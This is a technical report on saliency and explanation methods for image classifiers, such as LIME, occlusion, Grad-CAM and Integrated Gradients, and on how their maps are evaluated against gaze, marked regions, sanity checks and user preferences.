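LIME hides several superpixels at a time instead of one patch. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, describe the steps in the standard software, which differ slightly from those in the original paper:

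1. Divide the photograph into superpixels with a segmentation algorithm. The default is Quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position.
2. Make a set of altered photographs, typically 1,000, deciding at random for each superpixel whether to leave it visible or switch it off. The default is to fill a switched-off superpixel with its own average colour. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed it out.
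3. Run the classifier on every altered photograph and record the class score.
4. Give each altered photograph a weight, which is higher the fewer superpixels are off.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible.
6. Colour each superpixel by its weight in the formula, or display only the superpixels with the largest weights.

The linear formula has one term for each superpixel:

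g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Each z is 1 if the superpixel is visible and 0 if it is off, and d is the number of superpixels. The weight w₁ is the formula's estimate of how much the score rises when superpixel 1 is visible. LIME chooses the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's real score for an altered photograph, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is that photograph's weight, where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The weighting makes LIME "local" because the formula has to match the classifier for photographs close to the original, while errors on heavily altered ones matter less.

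A formula with 50 or 150 terms is hard to take in, so Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of terms. They selected K superpixels with Lasso, a fitting method that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then refitted their weights by ordinary least squares. For their pictures of a dog with a guitar, they set K to 10, showed the superpixels with positive weights and greyed out the rest. According to Lindl and colleagues, the software now uses ridge regression by default. This shrinks all the weights towards zero but rarely makes any exactly zero, so the list of superpixels is shortened at the display step.

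LIME tries only a tiny share of the possible combinations of superpixels. Fifty superpixels can be on or off in about 10¹⁵ combinations, but *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) used the defaults at the time, 50 superpixels and only 1,000 altered photographs. Even so, Ribeiro and colleagues took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network in 2016. Lindl and colleagues took 4.4 seconds with a modern graphics processor and the similar network Inception v3.

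### One example through both methods

Suppose a photograph contains two huskies, A and B, and a classifier gives a score of 1 if at least one of them is visible and 0 if neither is. Occlusion covers them one at a time with a patch. When the patch is on A, B is still visible, so the score stays at 1 and the drop is 0. The same happens when the patch is on B, so the occlusion map is blank.

LIME, with one superpixel for each dog, can try all four combinations:

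| Dog A | Dog B | Score | Prediction of the linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 1 | 1.25 |
| visible | hidden | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | visible | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | hidden | 0 | 0.25 |

If all four rows have equal weight, the best value for A is the average score with A visible minus the average score with A hidden, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. B also gets 0.5, so the LIME map marks both dogs equally. The constant w₀ is 0.25.

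The two dogs together decide the whole score, but a reader of the blank occlusion map would conclude that neither matters, and might start looking for a shortcut in the background. A reader of the LIME map would rightly conclude that both dogs matter. The score would stay at 1 if one dog were removed, but this reader might expect it to halve.

LIME's answer is also the same for classifiers that work quite differently. Suppose one classifier adds half a point for each dog it sees, and another gives a score of 1 only if it sees both dogs. The equally weighted fit gives 0.5 and 0.5 every time, whereas occlusion tells the three rules apart:

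| Rule | Occlusion, A and B | LIME, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Either dog is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each dog adds half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both dogs are necessary | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

These results depend on the settings. If the dogs sit close together, a patch large enough to cover both lowers the score from 1 to 0, and the occlusion map highlights them. LIME's result depends on how much each photograph counts. If each hidden dog cuts that amount to a tenth, the four rows count 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the weight LIME gives each dog under the either-dog rule falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. The more the photographs close to the original count, the closer LIME's weights get to the zero that occlusion gives when it hides one dog at a time.

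Hsu and Li found something similar in a real network. They trained VGG-16 to recognise eight kinds of landform, such as volcanoes and craters. In 73 images with several objects of the same kind, occlusion marked multiple objects in 30%, compared with 71% for Grad-CAM and 79% for Integrated Gradients. In 214 images of single objects with several prominent features, such as the bends of a river, the figures were 31%, 81% and 89%. The network gave one photograph of several volcanoes a probability of 1.00 for "volcano", but the occlusion map marked only one of them. Hsu and Li explain that a single volcano was enough to keep the probability at its maximum, so covering the others did not lower it.

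The low values correctly show the effect of covering one of the other volcanoes. They are misleading only if the reader wants to know everything the network could have used.

The same weakness appears with text. Ribeiro and colleagues tested explanations on text classifiers for which they already knew the important words. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because removing a single word often left a tree's prediction unchanged. LIME recovered more than 90% of the important words for both.

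### Why LIME's borders are crisp

LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same weight, so its map can change only at the borders the segmentation algorithm draws. If the algorithm groups a husky's dark ear and the dark tree behind it into one superpixel, the map shows them as a single sharp-edged region, even if the classifier used only the ear.

A different segmentation algorithm would divide the image differently. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested how much this matters for a ResNet-50 network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Many of the documents carry an identification code that differs by type, and earlier research found that models lose a lot of accuracy when the codes are obscured. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME with two kinds of segments: boxes around each piece of text, and superpixels from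 SLIC, an algorithm that makes compact patches of similar colour.

With the text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, far too low to appear in a map showing only the top few regions. The code is small, so SLIC tended to merge it with the surrounding blank paper. A developer using SLIC maps of the same network would probably have missed the shortcut.

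Older studies of photographs found similar results. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the areas LIME marked varied strongly between them. The areas marked using Quickshift, the default, agreed least with those a person had marked, a comparison that tests plausibility. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that superpixels can be misleading when one object partly hides another or when the image is noisy, and lets users draw the pieces by hand instead.

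Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tried many combinations of components from methods that cover parts of an image. On their automatic measure of quality, the segmentation made a significant difference, while the formula for turning scores into attributions, the usual focus of research on new methods, made little difference.

### When hidden pieces give themselves away

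Superpixels often follow the outline of an object, so a switched-off superpixel can leave a flat silhouette that the classifier still recognises. Lindl and colleagues show this problem with a photograph of a sticking plaster, which ImageNet calls a "Band Aid". They tried eight fill colours, including black, the average colour of the image and the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels. LIME never ranked the plaster as the most important piece, although the gradients suggested that it influenced the prediction. They explain that LIME works poorly when the fill resembles what it replaces, or when the shape of the superpixel reveals what was inside.

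One remedy is to paint in a realistic background. Agarwal and Nguyen did this with an image-generating network in a variant called LIME-G, and Lindl and colleagues used a newer generator in a variant called LILI. Lindl and colleagues compared the altered photographs with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features a network extracts from them. A lower score means the images are closer to real photographs. LILI's images scored 6.7, ordinary LIME's 30.5 and LIME-G's 56.5, so by this measure the older generator's images were less realistic than ordinary LIME's plain patches of colour.

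LILI did rank the plaster first, but generators can restore what a mask is meant to remove. When the mask left a thin rim of three rose hips uncovered, LILI's generator painted the rose hips back in from that rim. Lindl and colleagues had to widen the mask by eight pixels to remove them. LILI also takes about 12 seconds per explanation, nearly three times as long as LIME.

### Random seeds, segment counts and the number of pieces

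LIME chooses at random which superpixels to switch off, so two runs on the same photograph can give different maps. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, makes the map repeatable but no more accurate, because every run then has the same sampling error.

If LIME may display only one piece of the image with the two huskies, A and B are tied, and chance variation in the random sample can decide which of them appears. The classifier could therefore appear to rely on the left-hand dog with one seed and the right-hand dog with another.

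Changing the number of superpixels also changes their ranking. Suppose a husky's muzzle adds 0.40 to the score and its ear adds 0.10. If each is a single superpixel, the muzzle ranks first. If a finer segmentation splits the muzzle into eight superpixels that each add 0.05 but leaves the ear whole, a map of the top superpixel would show the ear, although the classifier has not changed.

The number of superpixels shown is also a choice, though the reader may mistake it for a finding. Ten out of 50 similar-sized superpixels cover a fifth of the photograph. If a program always shows ten, the map covers the same area whether the classifier relied on two superpixels or thirty.

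Recent studies use quite different settings under the name LIME:

| Study | Superpixels | Altered photographs | Fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Nguyen | 50 | 1,000 | Grey |
| Re Depaolini and Hasson | Up to 150 | 1,200 | Average colour of the photograph |
| Telnoff and colleagues | Depends on the segmentation | 100 to 8,000 | Black |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | About 32 | 256 | Average colour of the data |

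Using more samples reduces the random variation in LIME's maps. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proved that LIME's weights approach a fixed limit as the number of altered photographs grows. But that limit is specific to one segmentation, so more samples won't make maps from two different segmentations agree. The paper also found that the weights resemble Integrated Gradients attributions summed over each superpixel, so the two methods may be more alike than their maps look.

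### Checking the linear fit

LIME's weights describe the linear formula, so they describe the classifier only if the formula predicts its scores well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating this on the altered photographs and showing the result to the user. The usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z) (f(z) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted average of the classifier's scores. An R² of 1 means that the formula reproduces every score, and an R² of 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average. In the example with two huskies, R² is 1 if each dog adds half a point, and 0.67 if either dog alone is enough or if both are necessary. The lower value means that the dogs' contributions do not simply add up, which readers can't tell from the map alone.

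Published R² values for LIME are often modest. In the document study, Telnoff and colleagues found an average R² of 0.22 with SLIC, 0.39 with Quickshift, 0.51 with a plain 4 × 4 grid and 0.56 with text boxes. Re Depaolini and Hasson explained networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, and their averages ranged from about 0.43 to 0.60 depending on the network. They argue that weights from a poor approximation cannot count as an explanation, and advise reading their own LIME maps with caution.

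A decent R² is not enough to trust a LIME map either. When Re Depaolini and Hasson combined their 60 networks into one predictor, LIME's formula reached an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps correlated only moderately, at about 0.5 to 0.6, with maps made by covering patches of the image. R² can also be misleadingly high if it is calculated on the same altered photographs used to fit the formula, because a formula with many terms can fit chance patterns in a small sample. Testing the formula on new altered photographs avoids this.

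### How stable LIME's answers are

The document study also measured stability by rerunning LIME on the same image with the same segments and comparing the rankings of all the segments. A rank correlation of 1 means two runs put the segments in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.43 with Quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC, 0.93 with text boxes and 0.98 with the 4 × 4 grid. Quickshift was much less stable than SLIC even though its formula had the higher R², so one check can't replace the other.

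Much of this difference comes from the number of segments. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with increasingly fine grids, stability fell from 0.84 with a 4 × 4 grid to 0.62 with a 30 × 10 grid. LIME has to estimate a weight for each segment, so a finer segmentation needs more altered photographs to produce an equally stable map. The 4 × 4 grid gives a very stable map, but a coarse one because it divides the page into only 16 squares.

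LIME's rankings appear more stable for ordinary photographs. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet images, keeping the superpixels fixed and using Inception v3. Agreement between the ten rankings, measured by Kendall's W, averaged 0.889, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs. This covers only the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, which are the easiest to rank consistently. The many superpixels with weights near zero can easily swap ranks. Someone who sees only the top pieces would therefore notice less instability than you would expect from the figures for documents. The painted backgrounds made the rankings slightly less stable in LILI, which scored 0.852, and considerably less stable in LIME-G, which scored 0.723.

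Re Depaolini and Hasson ran a harder test of stability. They retrained the last part of each network ten times and compared the LIME maps for the same image. The maps as a whole correlated well, at 0.76 to 0.88, but the top 5% of each map overlapped by only 39% to 52% (the shared area divided by the combined area). Some of that variation comes from real differences between the retrained networks and some from LIME's sampling.

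Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME in 2016 as fairly robust to sampling noise, because it gives more weight to altered photographs that are close to the original. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that this weighting can make LIME unstable. If each of 50 superpixels has an even chance of being off, a typical altered photograph has about 25 of them off. If each of those adds 1 to the squared distance and σ is 1, the photograph's weight is e⁻²⁵, about one 70-billionth of the original's. Almost all the samples then have very little effect on the fit, and the penalty in ridge regression pulls the coefficients towards zero. With σ set to 5, the same photograph would have a weight of 0.37. One version of *GLIME* avoids the problem by sampling lightly altered photographs more often, and it approaches the same limit as LIME with far fewer samples.

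## Measurements of the maps made without readers

A computer can score an attribution map without anyone looking at it. Each score compares the map with a reference, such as an even spread of importance, a hand-drawn outline, a record of where people looked, or the map of a scrambled network. The score depends heavily on the choice of reference, and also on details such as the size of the map.

### How compact the map is

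Two common measures of compactness start by dividing every value in the map by the total, so that the values add up to 1. Energy concentration is the share held by the highest-scoring pixels, for instance the top 10%. Entropy measures how widely the importance is spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is one pixel's share of the total. For example, a map might have ten pixels with shares of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The top 10% is a single pixel, so the concentration is 40%. The entropy is 1.81. A perfectly even map would have a concentration of 10% and an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten pixels. If one pixel held the whole total, the concentration would be 100% and the entropy would be 0.

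The entropies of two maps are comparable only if the maps have the same number of pixels and the entropies use the same logarithm base. If a program enlarges the ten-pixel map by turning each pixel into a block of four, the picture looks the same but its entropy rises from 1.81 to 3.19. With base-2 logarithms, the original map's entropy would be 2.61.

Neither measure depends on where the pixels are. Shuffling a map's pixels at random could turn a neat blob into scattered dots, and both numbers would stay the same. The measures show how unequal the pixel values are, which is only part of what makes a map clear.

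In *Explainable AI for sign language recognition models*, El-Qoraychy, Mualla and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to three of the four methods. They trained two VGG19 networks to recognise the letters of the American Sign Language alphabet, one from colour photographs and one from black-and-white silhouettes of the hand. The figures are averages over six letters and both networks. The last row gives the values for an even map of 64 × 64 pixels, the size of the input images.

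| Map | Top 5% of pixels | Top 10% | Top 20% | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 10.8% | 21.6% | 43.1% | 7.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.3% | 13.5% | 29.5% | 9.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.8% | 12.4% | 23.0% | 8.31 |
| Even map | 5% | 10% | 20% | 8.32 |

LIME's maps are the most compact on both measures. Grad-CAM's maps are more concentrated than those of Integrated Gradients on one measure, but their higher entropy suggests that they are more diffuse.

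The disagreement probably arises because the program enlarged the Grad-CAM maps further than the others before measuring their entropy. The paper doesn't name the kind of logarithm it used, but the entropies appear to use natural logarithms. Judging by their shares, the Integrated Gradients maps were nearly even, and their entropy of 8.31 is just below the natural-logarithm maximum of 8.32 for a map of 64 × 64 pixels. With base-2 logarithms it would have been close to 12. If all three figures use natural logarithms, Grad-CAM's 9.32 is impossible for a map of that size and requires at least 11,000 pixels. Its higher entropy therefore isn't evidence that Grad-CAM was more diffuse than Integrated Gradients.

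Grad-CAM's reported shares are also inconsistent with each other. The top 10% of pixels are the higher-scoring half of the top 20%, so they must hold at least half of that group's share. The paper reports 29.5% for the top 20%, so the top 10% should hold at least 14.75%, but it reports 13.5%. At least one of the two reported figures doesn't follow the paper's formula.

The small images also put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. El-Qoraychy and colleagues say only that they applied it to "a chosen convolutional layer". If it was the last one, as is usual, VGG19 would have shrunk a 64-pixel image to a 4 × 4 grid, leaving Grad-CAM 16 values for the whole hand. In the sign for "m", three fingers fold over the thumb, and in the sign for "n", two do. The silhouette network mistook "n" for "m", and its Grad-CAM maps for the two letters were nearly identical. El-Qoraychy and colleagues take this as a sign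 that the network had failed to find the fingers, but a grid with cells 16 pixels wide could hardly have shown the difference.

LIME's lead may come partly from a display setting. The share of importance in its top pixels doubles each time the area doubles, from 10.8% to 21.6% to 43.1%, which happens when all those pixels have the same value. They would have the same value if the map showed the selected superpixels at full strength and blanked out the rest. If such a map marks half the image, its top 10% of pixels hold 20% of the importance. Setting the program to show fewer superpixels, covering a quarter of the image, would raise that figure to 40% without changing the classifier or LIME's weights.

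The almost even result for Integrated Gradients is surprising for a method known for sharp speckle. The way the program handled negative values may explain it. Suppose that, of ten pixels, one has an attribution of −1, eight have 0, and one has 1. If the program uses only the size of each number, the pixel with 1 holds 50% of the total. If it instead adds 1 to every value to remove the negatives, the eight pixels that had no importance now have some, and the top pixel's share falls to 20%.

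### Overlap with a marked region

Compactness does not measure whether a map marks the right place. To check this, researchers usually keep only the parts of the map with values above a cut-off and compare the resulting region with one that someone has marked. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose an image has 100 squares, a husky fills 20 of them, and the map marks 30, of which 15 are on the husky. The two regions together cover 35 squares, so the IoU is 15/35, or 0.43. A looser map that marks 60 squares, including all 20 on the husky, has an IoU of only 0.33 because of the 40 extra squares. IoU is also low for thin targets. If the target is a line covering five squares, a map that marks those five and 20 of their neighbours scores 0.20.

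Ogbomo-Harmitt, Muffoletto and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring interpretability in deep learning prediction of successful ablation therapy*, used IoU to compare Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion. Ablation treats atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the heart's rhythm, by destroying small areas of tissue that keep the disorder going. The researchers simulated three ways of doing this on flattened images of the heart's left atrium, some from patients' scans and some synthetic. They then trained a small convolutional network to predict from the pattern of scar tissue which treatments would work. The network never saw where the simulated treatments destroyed tissue, so the researchers could use these places, called lesions, as the marked region. They kept the above-average part of each map and measured its overlap with the lesions in 50 test cases:

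| Where the treatment is applied | Grad-CAM | LIME | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the pulmonary veins | 0.063 | 0.077 | 0.065 |
| Along the edges of scar tissue | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| At the centres of rotating electrical waves | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Grad-CAM did best for the second and third treatments, by statistically significant margins. The areas it marked also contained less healthy tissue (25% to 27%) than those marked by occlusion (36% to 38%) or LIME (47% to 63%). All three methods did badly for the pulmonary veins, possibly because the simulations left out the electrical triggers in those veins that the real treatment is meant to isolate.

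Ogbomo-Harmitt and colleagues suggest that LIME and occlusion did worse partly because they cannot tell classes apart. This explanation is doubtful because both methods measure changes in the score of one chosen class, and Ribeiro and colleagues got different LIME maps for different labels of the same photograph.

The larger problem is that the study uses the same overlap to conclude both that Grad-CAM gives the best maps and that the network relied on the tissue around the lesions. The first conclusion follows only if the network did rely on that tissue, and the second follows only if the maps are faithful. Most lesions of the second and third kinds also lie in areas dense with scar tissue, which is visible in the input. A map that only marked the scars would therefore overlap with many lesions, whatever the network had learned about treatment.

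In the terrain study described earlier, Hsu and Li also compared occlusion and Grad-CAM, with Integrated Gradients in place of LIME. They did not calculate an overlap. They counted how many maps met each of several goals, without giving a rule for deciding, so the percentages are closer to expert judgements than to measurements:

| Goal | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
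| Shows the object's shape accurately | 76% | 44% | 79% | 826 |
| Highlights the important regions | 81% | 58% | 87% | 826 |
| Is clear when the image has several high-contrast areas | 86% | 87% | 53% | 207 |
| Is clear when object and background look alike | 82% | 78% | 50% | 152 |

Here Grad-CAM did worse than occlusion at marking the right region. It marked an oval crater with a circle, and in one photograph of sand dunes it highlighted the area around the dunes. Integrated Gradients followed shapes best but was the least clear in difficult images. In a photograph of an erupting volcano, it also marked the plume and the coastline. In a photograph of an iceberg tongue, which is white ice against a white glacier, its marks spread over much of the picture.

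Hsu and Li got similar results on a second set of 540 images, so the pattern does not depend on one collection. But marking the object and showing its shape are the right goals only if the network used the object itself. If it had learned to recognize dunes by the kind of desert around them, the Grad-CAM map that Hsu and Li counted as a failure would have been the faithful one.

### Comparison with where people look

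Researchers also compare explanation maps with eye-tracking data. Eye trackers record where people look in an image and for how long, and researchers smooth these points into a heatmap. They usually measure agreement by the correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

An early comparison, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021), used 284 photographs of Mexican buildings. People had looked at the photographs to identify the architectural style, and a VGG16 network had been trained to do the same. Whether Integrated Gradients matched people's gaze better than plain gradients depended on the measure. The average correlation with gaze was 0.40 for Grad-CAM, 0.24 for plain gradients and 0.14 for Integrated Gradients. On a second measure, based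 on the total difference between the maps, Integrated Gradients scored 0.57, almost level with Grad-CAM's 0.59 and ahead of plain gradients at 0.50.

Part of Grad-CAM's lead in correlation probably comes from its blur. Smoothed gaze maps and Grad-CAM maps both consist of soft blobs, whereas Integrated Gradients maps have high and low values side by side. Blurring an Integrated Gradients map would probably raise its correlation with the gaze map without revealing anything more about the network.

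*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, but of this report's four methods it tested only Grad-CAM, on the convolutional network ResNet-50. The Grad-CAM maps' average correlation with human gaze was 0.74 for birds, 0.68 for faces and 0.15 for chest X-rays.

The three sets of gaze data come from different tasks, which makes the figures hard to compare. For the birds, 25 non-experts first compared two similar species and then had three seconds to say which one a new photograph showed. For the faces, 20 people looked wherever they liked, whereas the network had to name the emotion. The X-ray data come from one radiologist. Radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule out disease, so their gaze covers more than the evidence for a diagnosis.

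People and a model can use different strategies even when their maps correlate fairly well. People looked mainly at the nose and around the eyes, while the heatmaps for ResNet-50 emphasised the mouth and cheeks. A face takes up a limited part of the photograph, so two maps that fall on it will correlate to some extent even if they mark different features.

Stefani and colleagues also used Jensen–Shannon similarity, which compares how two maps divide up their total importance and runs from 0 to 1. The X-ray maps made by applying a version of LRP to Mamba, a newer type of network, had the highest score, 0.82. However, their correlation with the radiologist's gaze was −0.01. The researchers conclude that the maps mark the right region but with the wrong strength.

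A nearly even map would produce the same pair of numbers. Suppose an image has four pixels, the radiologist's gaze is split among them as 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, and the map's values are 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24. The Jensen–Shannon similarity is 0.99 because both are spread over the whole image, but the correlation is exactly 0. A high similarity to a gaze that covers most of an X-ray is therefore weak evidence that the map highlights anything specific.

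Agreement with gaze does not rise with accuracy either. Stefani and colleagues trained one vision transformer in full and another with most of its layers frozen. On X-rays, the frozen model's maps were more similar to gaze (0.65 against 0.48), although it classified fewer images correctly (74% against 81%). Its maps correlated less with gaze, however (−0.04 against 0.16).

### Scrambling the network

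Overlap and gaze do not show whether a map depends on what the network has learned. An edge detector, a simple program that outlines everything in a photograph, can produce a picture that looks like an explanation without using a classifier. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues published two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, either layer by layer or all at once, and makes the map again. The second trains a network on the same photographs with shuffled labels, so there is no real connection between image and label to learn. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change greatly in both tests.

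According to Ayyar and colleagues' summary, Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed when the tests scrambled the later layers, which combine the evidence for each class. This is a serious problem for Guided Grad-CAM, because people use it for its sharp detail. The tests did not include occlusion or LIME.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because its maps for scrambled networks still showed the object in the photograph. With a black baseline, black pixels always get a score of zero, so a white cup on a black table still appears in the map even when the gradients are random.

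Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that the maps had appeared not to change because the analysis ignored whether attributions were positive or negative and included pixels that were zero only because of the baseline. When they corrected for both, the Integrated Gradients maps of trained and random networks were uncorrelated. They acknowledged that it was still unclear how viewers would interpret the difference. The numbers can change completely while the picture still shows a cup, so a person looking at a map of only their sizes could easily miss the change.

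Later researchers questioned these tests. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the results depend partly on the task. If the object is the only thing any network could use, even good maps for a trained and a scrambled network may look alike. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can easily get high scores. They also found that scrambling only the later layers leaves strong signals from the earlier layers largely in place, so part of a map should remain unchanged.

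If a method fails these tests, the failure needs a good explanation, but the tests are easy to pass. A program that drew random dots determined by the network's weights would pass, because new weights would give new dots. The crisp borders in a LIME map come from the photograph, so they would survive any scrambling of the network's weights, although the weights LIME assigns to the superpixels would change.

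### Covering the pixels that the map ranks highest

A more direct test of faithfulness is to cover the pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how much the class score falls. Suppose the husky score starts at 0.90. If covering the top 10% of pixels lowers it to 0.20 for one map and to 0.60 for another, the first map was better at identifying pixels the score depends on. Researchers average the falls over many images and several amounts of covering.

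Like occlusion, this test relies on photographs unlike those the network learned from. It may also favour methods that themselves cover parts of the image. Dembinsky and colleagues used a test of this kind on a ResNet-18 network and found that such methods often scored high from the start. They describe it as a test of how sensitive the model is to one way of altering images, not as proof that the map's meaning is correct.

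### When training makes the maps look right

The overlap studies could not establish what the network relied on, but Dembinsky and colleagues built a set of images for which they knew this. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the type of garment in up to 95% of the training images. They could then test each network on the garment alone, on the shortcut alone, and on images in which the shortcut no longer matched the label.

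They used these images to study explanation-guided learning, which trains a network both to give the right answers and to produce maps that fall on the right object. One version penalises the network whenever its gradient map marks anything outside the garment. Another adds training images that show only the garment and does not use the maps.

Training on the maps raised the share of importance inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with an unreliable shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. The networks whose maps improved the most were therefore not the ones that best learned to ignore the shortcut.

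The improvement was clearest in Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods, because the training had worked on gradients, and weaker in occlusion and LIME. The study did not include Grad-CAM. If a developer trains a network this way and then checks it with Integrated Gradients, the map may look reassuring mainly because the training targeted something very similar to what the map shows.

In one case, the covering test detected the mismatch. When a corner square matched the label 95% of the time, a combination of the training methods made ResNet-18 more accurate and less dependent on the square, and moved its maps towards the garment. But the maps became less faithful by the covering test, and Dembinsky and colleagues suggest this was because the maps had moved further towards the garment than the network had. Before this training, maps that marked the square could be highly faithful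 but would have scored badly for overlap with the garment.

These experiments use small, artificial images, and the size of the effect may differ for medical scans or ordinary photographs. They are still strong evidence that a plausible map does not prove what a network relies on, because the researchers could test whether the network relied on the shortcut by removing it.

### When maps agree or disagree

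Hsu and Li recommend using several methods together so that the results can confirm each other. El-Qoraychy and colleagues did this for the simple signs "a" and "l". Grad-CAM, LIME and Integrated Gradients all marked the hand, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the networks recognised these signs robustly.

Agreement of this kind can have other causes. In the silhouette images, everything except the hand is black, so Integrated Gradients with the usual black baseline gives the background zero attribution whatever the network does. The hand also takes up much of each cropped photograph, so even a method that always marked the centre would agree with the others. Agreement is more informative when the methods have different weaknesses and the image has several plausible places to mark.

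Maps often disagree even when the predictions are good. Re Depaolini and Hasson adapted six pretrained convolutional networks to predict how authentic 25 people had found 1,367 AI-generated images. The predictions of the two best networks had correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with the ratings. Inconsistency in the ratings and the networks limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.78. But maps made with the same method generally agreed only weakly across networks.

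The maps may still be correct, since different networks can reach similar predictions from different parts of an image. But a map from one successful network is weak evidence of what people looked for when they judged the images. For example, the two VGG networks predicted authenticity mostly by tracking image quality, which people's authenticity ratings closely followed. A heatmap captioned "authenticity" could therefore be faithful to such a network and still mark signs of quality.

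Different methods can also disagree about the same predictor, as LIME and patch covering did when the researchers combined their networks. A developer can conclude from such a disagreement that at least one of the maps is incomplete or measures something different, but not which one. To find out, the developer has to change the image, for example by removing a suspected shortcut, and check whether the prediction changes.

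### From measurements to readers

None of these measurements involves a person trying to use a map. A program can detect a difference of 0.02 between neighbouring pixels that nobody would see, and it compares values that the display may later stretch, cut off or colour. Readers also have expectations about what a husky or a diseased lung should look like, and they may stop looking for other explanations once they see that the map marks the husky. Kares and colleagues found that mathematical measures and people's performance favoured different methods.

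Several of the studies still comment on how clear or useful their maps are to readers. Stefani and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's broad patches may suit radiologists better than fine detail when a disease affects a whole region of the lung, but they did not ask any radiologists. Ogbomo-Harmitt and colleagues call the Grad-CAM maps "more interpretable" because they overlap better with the lesions, although no clinician had tried to interpret them. They also cite an X-ray study that tested its explanations on more than 100 people without medical training, and say that testing with people should become standard.

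## Which maps people say they prefer and understand

In the simplest studies, people give their opinion by choosing between two maps or giving a score from 1 to 5. Researchers have compared Grad-CAM and LIME directly this way, and in two small studies most people chose Grad-CAM. Researchers have rarely collected ratings of Integrated Gradients, and even more rarely of occlusion.

### Grad-CAM against LIME

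Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, trained a small convolutional network to name the LEGO bricks in a photograph. Ten people with varying knowledge of deep learning answered ten questions. Each question showed a photograph with a Grad-CAM map and a LIME map, and participants chose the map that made them trust the system more, without knowing which method had produced it. On average, 80% chose Grad-CAM and 20% chose LIME.

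With only ten people, a split of eight to two or wider would turn up about 11% of the time if each person chose by tossing a coin. Asking each of them ten questions is less informative than asking a hundred people one question each, because someone who dislikes LIME's cut-out pieces will probably dislike them every time. Cian and colleagues call the evaluation informal.

The researchers also hid the network's prediction so that its correctness would not sway the vote. But a photograph could contain up to ten bricks. A participant who didn't know which one a map explained couldn't check whether it marked the right brick, and had little to judge except how the map looked.

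The network had not earned much trust either. It got 85% of the labels right, but every photograph lacks at least 75 of the 85 kinds of brick, so a program that always answered "absent" would be right at least 88% of the time. (The researchers had trained the network to avoid overlooking bricks, which lowers its accuracy on this measure.) The maps from Grad-CAM, the method that inspired more trust, also gave the researchers good reasons to doubt the network, because they showed that it sometimes relied on the background or confused the bricks with each other.

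*Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists. Sixteen had never used AI tools for medical imaging. The clinicians saw Grad-CAM and LIME maps for convolutional networks that detect pneumonia in X-rays and COVID-19 in CT scans. Nineteen preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME.

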